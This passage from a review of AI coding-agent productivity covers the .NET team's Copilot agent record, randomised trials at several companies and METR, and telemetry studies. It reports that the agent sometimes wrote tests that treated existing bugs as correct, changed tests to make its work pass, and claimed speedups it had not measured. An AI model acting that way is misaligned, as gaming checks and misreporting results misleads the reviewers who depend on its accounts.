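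Toub is more worried about tests. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines in the agent's merged changes, compared with 49.9% in a sample of 500 merged pull requests by people. The agent sometimes wrote a test that treated an existing bug as the correct behaviour. An engineer who later fixes that bug will see the test fail and may think the fix is at fault. Such a test could go unnoticed for years, and it would never appear in a revert rate.

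### Which tasks worked

The agent did best at removing old code, with a success rate of 84.7%. The rate was 75.6% for writing tests, 69.4% for bug fixes (by far the largest group, with 317 pull requests) and 64.5% for new features. Performance work had the lowest rate of the named categories, at 54.5%. The agent could write complicated optimisations when told exactly what to do, but it was hard to find out whether a change made the program faster. The agent would write that code now ran twice as fast without having measured anything, and the team had to insist on benchmark results before merging.

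The size of a change mattered less. The success rate was 80.0% for changes of up to ten lines and 64.0% for those of 101 to 500 lines, but it rose to 71.9% for changes of more than a thousand lines. Toub thinks the largest changes did well because they were mostly mechanical, such as updates to generated code. Only 32 of them had been merged or closed, so the higher rate may be partly due to chance.

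The record provides little evidence about the agent's performance in C++, the language used for much of the runtime's lowest layer. The agent made more mistakes in C++ than in C#. It also ran only on Linux, so it could write code for Windows but couldn't compile or test it. The team mostly avoided giving it such work. Toub warns that the high success rates for this part of the codebase come from a few carefully chosen tasks.

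Practice with the agent seems to have made little difference to success rates. The ten heaviest users among the 70 engineers accounted for 58% of the agent's pull requests and had a combined success rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other 60. Individual rates ranged from the low 30s to the low 80s, which Toub attributes mainly to the kind of task each person assigned. Two engineers on the same team, using the same agent with the same instructions, could therefore have had very different experiences of it.

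### A Saturday and a flight

On a Saturday in October 2025, while at a birthday party with one of his children, Toub spent about an hour on his phone picking bug reports and requests from the project's backlog and assigning them to the agent. He chose more than 20 that looked clear and small enough. By evening he had reviewed 22 pull requests.

Toub describes four of them in detail. One fixed a bug that occasionally made lookups fail when several parts of a program used the same object at once. He had included his suspected cause in the prompt. The agent confirmed it, fixed the bug and added a test, and the review took about ten minutes.

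Another was a bug in the code that matches text patterns (regular expressions), in a part Toub didn't know well. The agent found it and submitted a one-line fix, which he checked in five minutes. He thinks finding it himself would have taken hours, perhaps a day. By the first section's arithmetic, assuming ten minutes of prompting and checking against four hours by hand, the agent would save time overall if it succeeded more than one time in 24.

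The other two pull requests were closed. In one, the agent did what the request asked and made .NET reject certain odd-looking patterns. It had to change some tests to make them pass, and when Toub read those changes he realised that the team had allowed the patterns on purpose. He closed both the pull request and the original request, and thinks he saved several hours of investigation. The other pull request was meant to switch a function to the cryptography built into Windows. It took more than 20 commits and several rounds of feedback, the agent couldn't test its work on Windows, and the result made some programs larger. The team learned something about the agent's limits from it, but it is hard to call it a success.

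Toub describes most of the 22 pull requests as reasonable attempts but doesn't say how many he merged. The repository's success rate for October as a whole was 58.8%, and 48 of the month's 86 agent pull requests were Toub's.

Some of this was work that nobody would otherwise have done soon. Of the 464 agent pull requests that Toub could link to a backlog request, 93 addressed requests more than two years old. Like the extra tasks at Anthropic, this work can't have been very urgent.

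For the second experiment, on 6 January 2026, Toub flew across the country to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond with a phone and no way to charge his laptop. He had opened nine pull requests by the time he landed, and seven were later merged. One of the nine removed obsolete settings from 112 files, which he thinks would have taken a couple of tedious hours at a laptop. Even this simple job needed supervision, because the agent at first searched only part of the codebase and Toub had to tell it to search the rest.

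He estimated that each of the nine pull requests needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours on a plane he had created five to nine hours of work, much of it for other people. The estimate may well be low, since one of the pull requests added 8,359 lines. He writes that the person who starts the work thinks "nine PRs!!" while the reviewers think "nine PRs??". A week later, three of the nine were still open, although he had been reminding his colleagues about them.

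This is the problem Glyph complained about, passing the checking on to reviewers, described from the pull request author's side. The agent's merged pull requests also took more discussion, with a median of 10 comments compared with 7 for those by human authors. Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human feedback on the agent's work, although the number of people reviewing it each month grew from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026.

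### The mockery of May 2025

The first weeks had gone badly, and the public was watching. LeadDev's *Is GitHub's coding agent your newest junior dev?* (2025) describes an early task to fix a bug in which a certain text pattern made the program crash by reading past the end of its input. The agent added a check that stopped the program at the end of the input, but didn't look into why it had read too far. Toub pointed this out. He also noted that the new tests weren't running, because the agent hadn't added their file to the project, and later that they were failing. He eventually closed the pull request because the agent couldn't reach the packages it needed to build and test the code.

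Programmers on Hacker News, a discussion site, found this very funny. One compared the agent to an outsourcing firm that charges three dollars an hour and sends back work that never runs. Others felt sorry for the reviewers. Some went to GitHub to comment. Pull request 115762, about reading the Unicode version on iOS, drew over a hundred comments, many of them hostile, before the maintainers had to lock the discussion.

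Some of the criticism was fair. One commenter asked why Microsoft hadn't tried the agent internally first, and another wouldn't have asked a colleague to review a change that was still failing its tests. The defenders also had a reasonable case, arguing that an open experiment showed what the tool could really do. One of them thought the team was testing whether a machine could solve minor issues with little guidance, and that it couldn't yet. That was about right for May 2025, when the agent's success rate was 41.7% (10 of 24 pull requests merged).

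Toub said in the discussion that the requests came from the maintainers, who were experimenting. When people asked why the agent didn't build its code before submitting it, he answered that it did, and that its session logs showed it "trying to build and run". According to Microsoft's 2026 report, the agent couldn't compile the changes it submitted. It works behind a firewall that blocks most outside connections by default, so it couldn't download the packages that the build requires. The team hadn't known about the firewall's rules, and nobody had written instructions telling the agent how to build the code.

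Anyone who read only the pull request would have thought the tool was ignoring obvious errors. The logs showed that it wasn't, but few people read them before joking about it.

Toub concludes, "The failure wasn't in the AI, it was in our preparation." This is a little generous to the product, because the firewall was one of its default settings. If Microsoft's own developers didn't know about it, other customers were likely to run into it too.

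### Was there a mandate?

Many commenters believed that Microsoft's management had forced the team to use the agent. Toub denied this, writing that there was "no mandate for us" to assign issues to Copilot in this way.

About a month later, Business Insider reported on an internal email from Julia Liuson, the president of Microsoft's developer division. Liuson told managers to consider employees' use of AI tools in performance reviews, according to *'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025). HR Grapevine (2025) quotes the email as calling AI use "core to every role and every level", and adds that Microsoft was considering a formal metric for the next financial year. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News had already claimed in May that GitHub's staff had to report their AI use in their annual reviews.

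Toub's denial and Liuson's email are compatible. He was talking about one experiment with one agent in May, and the June email was about AI in general. The usage figures also support his denial that managers had ordered the team to use this agent. The team opened 24 agent pull requests in the last thirteen days of May but only 13 in all of June, and Toub himself opened none in the runtime that month.

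Still, the critics had guessed the company's direction correctly. Liuson's email very probably applied to the .NET team, because it makes tools for developers. An engineer whose manager will consider AI use in a performance review isn't entirely free to ignore AI. LeadDev asked Microsoft whether it set targets for using the agent and got no reply.

### Preparation or better models

The team fixed the setup before the end of May by letting the agent through the firewall to the packages it needed and writing a file of instructions on how to build the code. Over the following months it added rules that an experienced colleague would already know. For example, tests shouldn't check the exact wording of an error message, because the message may appear in another language. Another of Microsoft's .NET teams was giving similar advice by July. Microsoft (2025) recommended a setup that runs to the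 end even if the build fails, since the agent's task may be to fix that build.

Toub reports a success rate of 38.1% for pull requests before the first of these changes and 69% afterwards. He attributes the improvement to better preparation rather than better models, and his main lesson from the ten months is that "preparation matters more than the model".

The first of those percentages comes from very few cases. The team had opened only 24 agent pull requests by the end of May, and the only count that fits is 8 merged out of 21. A sample that small is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 21% to 59%. The 69% is an average over almost everything that followed, and Toub's monthly figures suggest that the rise came in two steps:

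| Period | Agent PRs opened | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 24 | 41.7% |
| June–October 2025 | 174 | about 62% |
| November 2025–March 2026 | 680 | about 71% |

Preparation probably explains much of the first step, although the numbers are small. An agent that can't compile its code has no way to find its own mistakes, and the team made compiling possible.

The second step is harder to explain because the instructions and the models both kept improving during those months while the team was learning which tasks to assign, and their effects can't be separated using the record. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at launch and on Sonnet 4 or 4.5 by October, and users could later choose a model. Toub writes that newer models noticeably improved the results and that tasks that had failed in May were now succeeding. The team also steered away from open-ended problems. Task choice alone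 could have a large effect, since the success rate was 30 points higher for removing old code than for performance work.

To separate the effect of preparation from that of the model, someone would have to run the same tasks with and without the preparation. Microsoft came closer to this in the summer of 2026, when it published a comparison of the standard Copilot and a specialised agent. With vague prompts, the specialised agent solved 79 of 89 tasks and the standard one solved 59. With detailed prompts, each solved 61 of 63. If that holds more widely, specialised preparation helps most when the request is poor, and an engineer who describes the task well may hardly need it. The comparison is between two setups, though, so it can't show whether preparation matters more than the model.

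Toub's evidence supports the narrower claim that an agent without access to the build will fail at tasks it could otherwise have done. When an engineer reports that an agent is hopeless, it may therefore help to ask whether the agent could run the tests.

### Other public repositories

Toub also counted the agent's pull requests in six other public codebases that his team helps to maintain, over the same ten months.

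| Repository | What it is | Agent PRs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| microsoft/aspire | Tools for cloud applications, begun in 2023 | 1,130 | 64.8% |
| dotnet/runtime | Core of .NET | 878 | 67.9% |
| dotnet/efcore | Database access | 129 | 69.2% |
| dotnet/aspnetcore | Web framework | 254 | 71.2% |
| dotnet/roslyn | Compilers for C# and Visual Basic | 263 | 74.7% |
| modelcontextprotocol/csharp-sdk | Library for connecting AI models to other software, begun in 2025 | 182 | 77.3% |
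| dotnet/extensions | Libraries, including some for AI | 127 | 79.7% |

Together they had 2,963 pull requests and a success rate of 68.6%. The rates are closer than one might expect, given that the runtime has more than a hundred times as many lines of code as the smallest of the others.

Toub compares the runtime with the library begun in 2025, which has no old conventions for the agent to get wrong. The library's success rate was about nine percentage points higher, and its agent pull requests took a median of 17 hours from start to finish, compared with 50 for the runtime. Newer repositories did not consistently have higher success rates, however. Aspire is nearly as new as the library and has the lowest rate in the table, while the compilers, which have decades of history, are well above average. Aspire's team adopted the agent early and used it for almost a third of its pull requests,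 so the team may have tried it on a wider range of tasks. Seven repositories with overlapping teams are too few to show whether agents do better in new code, and Toub's team used the agent in about 60 others that aren't in the table.

Even so, this is far more than GitHub disclosed when it launched the agent in May 2025. On launch day, the agent's product lead, who posts as timrogers, wrote in Hacker News' *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent* thread that about 400 GitHub employees had used it in more than 300 repositories over nearly three months. The company had merged almost 1,000 of the agent's pull requests, but the product lead didn't say how many it had closed.

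Readers asked about this at once. One alluded to the wartime story of the engineers who studied bullet holes in returning bombers and forgot about the planes that had been shot down. Another objected that giving a number of merges isn't a bias, which is true, but customers can't work out from that number how often the agent fails. If GitHub's success rate was the same as the .NET team's that month, there would have been about 1,400 failures alongside a thousand merges. At the .NET team's rate for February 2026, there would have been about 430. The figures work out to two or three merged pull requests per employee in three months, so use was still light.

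GitHub later described some of the agent's work in the company's main codebase, such as fixing unreliable tests and adding an API for listing comments on security advisories. These examples show what the agent could do but don't include a success rate.

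## Randomised trials: gains at Microsoft, Accenture and Google, a slowdown in METR's

The .NET record shows how often maintainers merged an agent's work, but not whether the team got more done than it would have without the agent. Comparing a company's AI users with its other engineers doesn't answer that question either, because keen engineers adopt new tools first.

At a hypothetical company, the keenest engineers merge 12 pull requests a month and everyone else merges 8. The company buys a coding assistant that has no effect, and only the keenest engineers use it. Users still merge 50% more pull requests than non-users. Comparing the two groups can also understate a tool's benefit, if people mostly use it when they are stuck.

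In a randomised controlled trial, engineers are given the tool at random. Both groups then have about equal numbers of keen engineers and of people with easy projects or fast test suites, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. But randomising doesn't make the measure of output any better. If the assistant leads people to split their work into smaller pull requests, a trial that counts pull requests will show a gain even if they do no more work.

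### Code completion at three large companies

By far the largest trials took place at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a Fortune 100 manufacturer left unnamed in the published study. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to GitHub Copilot. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found that those using the tool completed 26% more tasks, counted mainly as pull requests. The study appeared in *Management Science* in 2026, but the trials date from roughly the first two years after Copilot's general release in June 2022, when the tool suggested code as people typed and ran on models weaker than GPT-4.

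The 26% estimate is also very uncertain. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues describe each of the three experiments as noisy on its own. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an earlier paper on the same research, in which access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

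Both ranges are below 26%, perhaps partly because some people who are given access to a tool don't use it. If access raises a group's average output by 10%, but only half the group uses the tool, the gain among users is about 20%, assuming that access does nothing for people who ignore it. The smaller number is more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy licences for everyone.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management. This fits the break-even calculation in the first section.

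MIT Sloan also reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments, and that the researchers analysed the data. Two of the six researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The researchers first registered the trial on 7 October 2024, according to the reference list of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. They already had the data by then. Slides from the same month, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), describe observing developers for up to fourteen months. The registration therefore couldn't commit the researchers to a method of analysis before they saw the results. An earlier commitment would have been reassuring with results this noisy.

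The slides list 5,114 developers, 247 more than the published study. The exclusions look reasonable, at least at Microsoft. Cui and colleagues cut the Microsoft sample from 1,746 people to 1,521, mostly by removing those who weren't software developers, according to the online appendix.

### One logging task at Google

Google ran a smaller trial in June and July 2024. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's software engineers the same task and let a randomly chosen half use three AI features, none of which was an agent. One completed code, one adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and one turned a written request into a suggested edit.

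The engineers had to make a fictional product log its messages to Google's storage system. They started from ten unfamiliar files of code, totalling 474 lines, and were done when every test passed. The task was closer to ordinary work than the one in a much-discussed earlier trial, in which freelancers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. Freelancers with Copilot finished 56% faster in that trial. About half of all the participants earned less than $10,000 a year.

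Google's engineers took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a saving of 16%. A simple statistical test gave a p-value of 0.038, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the AI features had no effect. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated a saving of 21%. This estimate is higher partly because they used the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow engineers. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 40% less time to about 3% more, and its p-value was 0.086, so it was not statistically significant.

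The adjustment made a difference because random assignment had, by chance, put more heavy coders in the AI group. In that group, 44% of engineers normally spent at least five hours a day coding, compared with 28% of the others, and people who code that much were faster at the task anyway. This imbalance probably explains part of the AI group's lead. The claim that Google found a significant speedup of 21% combines the p-value from one analysis with the estimate from another.

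Paradis and colleagues also suggest that senior engineers may gain more from AI, the opposite of the pattern at the other three companies. Their data hardly support this, because the p-value for the difference was 0.706 and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

The authors acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools, which nobody outside Google could use. The engineers' code also didn't have to pass Google's normal code review.

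### Sixteen developers on their own projects

METR's trial, which found a slowdown, took place outside large companies, with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues, who describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, counts METR's trial as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers.

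Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on corrections after review.

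METR's design has two advantages over the company trials. The tasks were fixed before randomisation, so nobody could raise their score by splitting work into smaller pieces. Tasks rather than people were randomised, so each developer's work with AI could be compared with the same developer's work without it. This makes the result fairly precise for these 16 people, though it is weaker evidence about anyone else.

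They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On a plain average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the coin had happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group, going by the developers' own forecasts, so Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with this equation:

log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the forecast of how long it would take without AI, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't explain. *β* compares times with and without AI for tasks with the same forecast. It was about 0.17, and since e^0.17 is about 1.19, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%.

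### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outsiders' predictions were further off, with economists who studied the plans for the trial expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers were quite good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. But they misjudged AI's effect, which is much harder to observe because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

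Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle somewhat more often. One said he spent the waiting time on Twitter. Several found the work less effortful, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Developers who found the work less tiring may well have concluded that it went faster. Glyph's explanation, that people remember the prompt that worked and forget the failures that took ten minutes, also fits.

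The misjudgment probably also helped cause the slowdown. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so if they had known which tasks it would slow down, they could have done those by hand and lost no time. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among the five factors they think contributed. But some developers may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier.

This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gains that engineers report in surveys, including Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. It doesn't show how much to adjust those figures. These 16 people were wrong by 39 percentage points, but an engineer at Amazon in late 2026 might be wrong by much less, or in the other direction.

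### Objections to the slowdown

METR's researchers largely agree with the objection that participants knew their code too well to need help. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they had done often. One developer said of a specialised part of a project that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was new to a feature of the version-control tool Git, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The models also lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers build up over years, such as which odd-looking lines have to stay because older programs depend on them.

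Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains in small new projects or unfamiliar code. Microsoft's Stephen Toub had that kind of experience when an agent found a bug in a part of .NET he didn't know well. Large companies employ both long-serving maintainers and recent hires, and the trial's results apply mainly to the maintainers.

Critics also objected that the participants had little practice with the tools. When the trial came out, Willison noted that their exposure to language models varied. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues gave them basic training and then checked whether experience helped. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and the slowdown didn't shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

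One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. This seemed to suggest that the skill takes longer to learn than most participants had had, and it gave some support to people who dismiss any bad result as a "skill issue". After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. With both developers included, the estimated effect of AI on the experienced group's speed is about zero. Practice may still matter a great deal, but this trial no longer provides evidence that it does.

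The models were among the best available at the time. That was a sufficient answer to criticism of them when the paper appeared in July 2025, but it has become less relevant with every release since. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. Soon after publication, one participant said he could believe AI had slowed him down in the spring, but the models had since improved so much that he found a slowdown much harder to believe. The authors had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change for these projects but left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules, and they thought a speedup might come soon.

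The small sample is a more lasting problem. Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown when they used other estimation methods, and when they used the length of the screen recordings instead of the developers' own time reports. But these checks can't show what would happen with 16 other developers on other projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a 2026 reanalysis, treats the trial as one of many that could have been run. A single trial can't show how much results vary between settings, so the reanalysis bases its estimate of that variation on collections of medical and economic trials.

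In the reanalysis, the estimate for METR's 16 developers barely changes, but the probability that AI slowed developers down on average across settings is only 66–79%. With the economic trials as a guide, a new trial with tools from the same period could plausibly have found anything from a 2.4-fold speedup to a 2.8-fold slowdown. These figures depend heavily on how closely coding trials resemble the economic trials, which nobody knows. Still, the reanalysis helps explain how two engineers could have had opposite experiences with the same tools in early 2025.

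### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and many had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones. The confidence intervals for both estimates include zero. More importantly, the researchers said that their data had become unreliable for measuring AI's effect.

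The problem was that developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, because "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed". Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

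A hypothetical example shows how much a trial can understate the time AI saves when developers leave out some tasks. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or 31% overall. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial would measure a saving of about 10%, even with perfect randomisation.

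METR therefore thinks that its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, though it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the change. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. There was some selection in the first trial too. A participant said afterwards that he had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing by hand, so the original estimate of a 19% slowdown may also have been somewhat too pessimistic.

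Agents have made it harder to measure how long a task takes. An engineer may start an agent on one task, work on another while it runs, and check a third in between. The time recorded for the first task then depends on whether the waiting counts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automatic analysis of agents' transcripts as one alternative. Another would be to randomly assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but would probably deter even more of those who are keen to use AI.

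Surveys cost less than randomised trials, and METR (2026) ran one between February and April 2026. It asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much more *value* they produced with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of 20. That is 20 times as fast, but without AI the researcher would probably have made a simple graph, and the interactive chart may be worth only a little more. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value, but METR says there are reasons to doubt figures of that size.

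### What carries over to the agents of late 2026

None of the trials tested current agents against work without AI:

| Trial | AI tools | Effect of AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer | Copilot's code completion, from 2022 | 26% more completed tasks | 6% to 46% more |
| Google | Completion and editing features, mid-2024 | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
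| Open-source developers, first trial | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning developers | Late-2025 tools, increasingly agents | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | The same | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

The first row measures output and the others measure time, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The trials also differ in who took part and how well those people knew the code. For these reasons, the rows in date order don't show how AI has progressed.

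Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) met the same difficulty in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of 45 studies of coding assistants published since 2023. Of these, 27 were explicitly about productivity and 18 about related matters such as satisfaction. The studies used 187 different measures, typically about five each, and differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Wittig and colleagues conclude that the assistants *can* support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't allow a simple answer for every context.

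They did find that results based on people's opinions were mostly positive, while objective and statistically tested results were more often neutral or negative. This suggests that the gap between felt and measured speed isn't unique to METR's 16 developers. The evidence is indirect, because the studies covered different tools and tasks, and many probably predate the everyday use of agents.

The most recent experiment gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight,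 so they were 1.8 times as fast.

The task suited agents because it is easy to check whether a script runs faster. Even so, if switching from one 2026 model to another can make this much difference, neither the 19% slowdown nor the 26% gain is a sensible estimate for an engineer using agents now. The pilot can't replace those estimates because everyone in it used AI.

Experts still work in familiar code and someone still has to check the result, but better models fail less often, and that has probably been enough to turn a slowdown into a speedup on many tasks. These trials can't show how often that happens in large companies. Company records do cover newer tools, but they mostly lack random assignment.

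Individual engineers could in principle repeat METR's design on themselves by listing their tasks, forecasting how long each will take and tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI, but they would need a lot of tasks. If one person's times vary about as much as those in the first trial, an experiment with 20 tasks could easily show anything from about 40% less time to 70% more, even if AI makes no difference. A threefold speedup would stand out from that noise, but a 20% gain would not.

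## Company records: heavier use at Microsoft and a firm told to double its output

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) used Microsoft's telemetry to follow 16,223 software engineers in the company's Cloud+AI organisation for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without Copilot. The engineers completed about 40% more pull requests in the heavy weeks. The study relied on telemetry because a company can't easily run a randomised trial of a coding assistant that most of its engineers already use. It would have to take the tool away from some of them, and the result would partly measure the disruption of losing it.

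The comparison sets each engineer only against themselves, so differences in enthusiasm or skill between engineers don't affect it. It is still affected by differences between the same engineer's weeks.

### Busy weeks

An engineer might spend one week finishing a feature and the next in planning meetings. In the first week the engineer would write a lot of code, use Copilot all day and open five pull requests, and in the second would do very little of this. Copilot use and output would rise and fall together even if Copilot had no effect on output.

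Heilman and colleagues tried to remove this effect by comparing weeks with similar hours in code editors and web browsers. Their model is

log(expected PRs) = engineer + week + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + usage

The engineer term accounts for each person's usual output, and the week term accounts for anything that affects everyone at once, such as a holiday. The usage term is 0 in weeks without Copilot, 0.190 in weeks with 1–41 interactions, 0.332 with 42–164, and 0.340 with 165 or more. Since e^0.340 is about 1.405, engineers completed 40.5% more PRs in the heaviest weeks than in weeks with the same hours and no Copilot. In weeks with 42–164 interactions, they completed 39% more.

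Copilot may also let engineers finish the same work in fewer hours. The model does not count this time saving, so the full effect could be larger.

The researchers also ran seven checks, and several are persuasive. Engineers' use of Copilot in Word, Excel and Teams was associated with a difference of about 3% at most in their PRs, which suggests that the pattern doesn't just reflect energetic weeks in which they used more AI of every kind. An engineer's Copilot use predicted a difference of only 1–2% in teammates' output, which is evidence against a team deadline being the cause. The increase was largest, at 70%, for PRs that touched seven or more files, so engineers weren't just cutting their work into smaller pieces.

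Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' PRs in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that engineers hadn't gained time for writing code by neglecting reviews. But a tool for writing code shouldn't help as much with reading someone else's, so the increase could also mean that heavy Copilot weeks were productive for other reasons.

The measure of use is a bigger problem. An "interaction" can be a prompt, an accepted suggestion or just a suggestion, and Copilot offers suggestions automatically as people type. An engineer who spends 20 hours typing new code will therefore see many more suggestions than one who spends 20 hours in the editor hunting for a bug, and will probably open more PRs as well, but their editor hours will be the same. In the model, heavy use is associated with as many extra PRs as about 16 more hours of coding (0.340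 divided by 0.021). That seems like a lot, and it may mean that editor hours are a poor measure of how much development happened.

Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could still explain part of the result. All three work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Their figure is good evidence that a person's Copilot use and output rise together, but weaker evidence that Copilot causes the whole 40%.

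Microsoft has since studied two newer tools, the command-line agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026, as the agents spread through the company. It estimates that adopters merged about 24% more PRs than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted all four months. These engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from the older tools.

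Engineers whose manager used Copilot CLI had 82% higher odds of trying it. The odds were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks as when none had. Whole teams therefore tended to start together, which makes it harder to separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else happening in the team.

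### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers, telling them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would measure progress by merged PRs per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records, which the researchers obtained on condition of anonymity. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. No employee of the company took part in the analysis.

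The company was unusually well suited to AI tools. It had several hundred engineers, paid for Cursor and later Claude Code with no spending limit, and encouraged people to experiment. He and his colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The firm reached its target of doubling output in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3, so new recruits don't explain the rise. On the chief technology officer's measure, which counts only merged PRs and includes people's idle months, output rose 2.31-fold.

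The company's spending on Claude Code grew much faster, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure comes to roughly $19 for every PR opened that month.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

A growing company changes in many ways in a year, so the doubling alone is weak evidence about AI. But the firm's developers started using AI at different times, some of them months before the email, so He and colleagues could estimate the effect of AI.

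The researchers used the tools' logs to find each developer's first month of AI use and compared the developer's output before and after it. They then subtracted the change in output over the same calendar months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, and averaged the results.

Suppose a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 26 after starting to use AI, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 23, a rise of 15%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.15 leaves a gain of 13% that might come from AI. If another developer starts five months later, the comparison uses colleagues' output from those later months. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

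The comparison is valid only if the output of developers who started using AI would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. The researchers found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead in the months before they started, which supports this assumption. But a developer might decide to try Claude Code and to work harder at the same time, and data from the earlier months would not reveal that.

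A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and it was higher still for developers who had accumulated a lot of AI-written code. The main estimate combines both effects at the company's April 2026 level of use and puts output at 1.46 times the level without AI.

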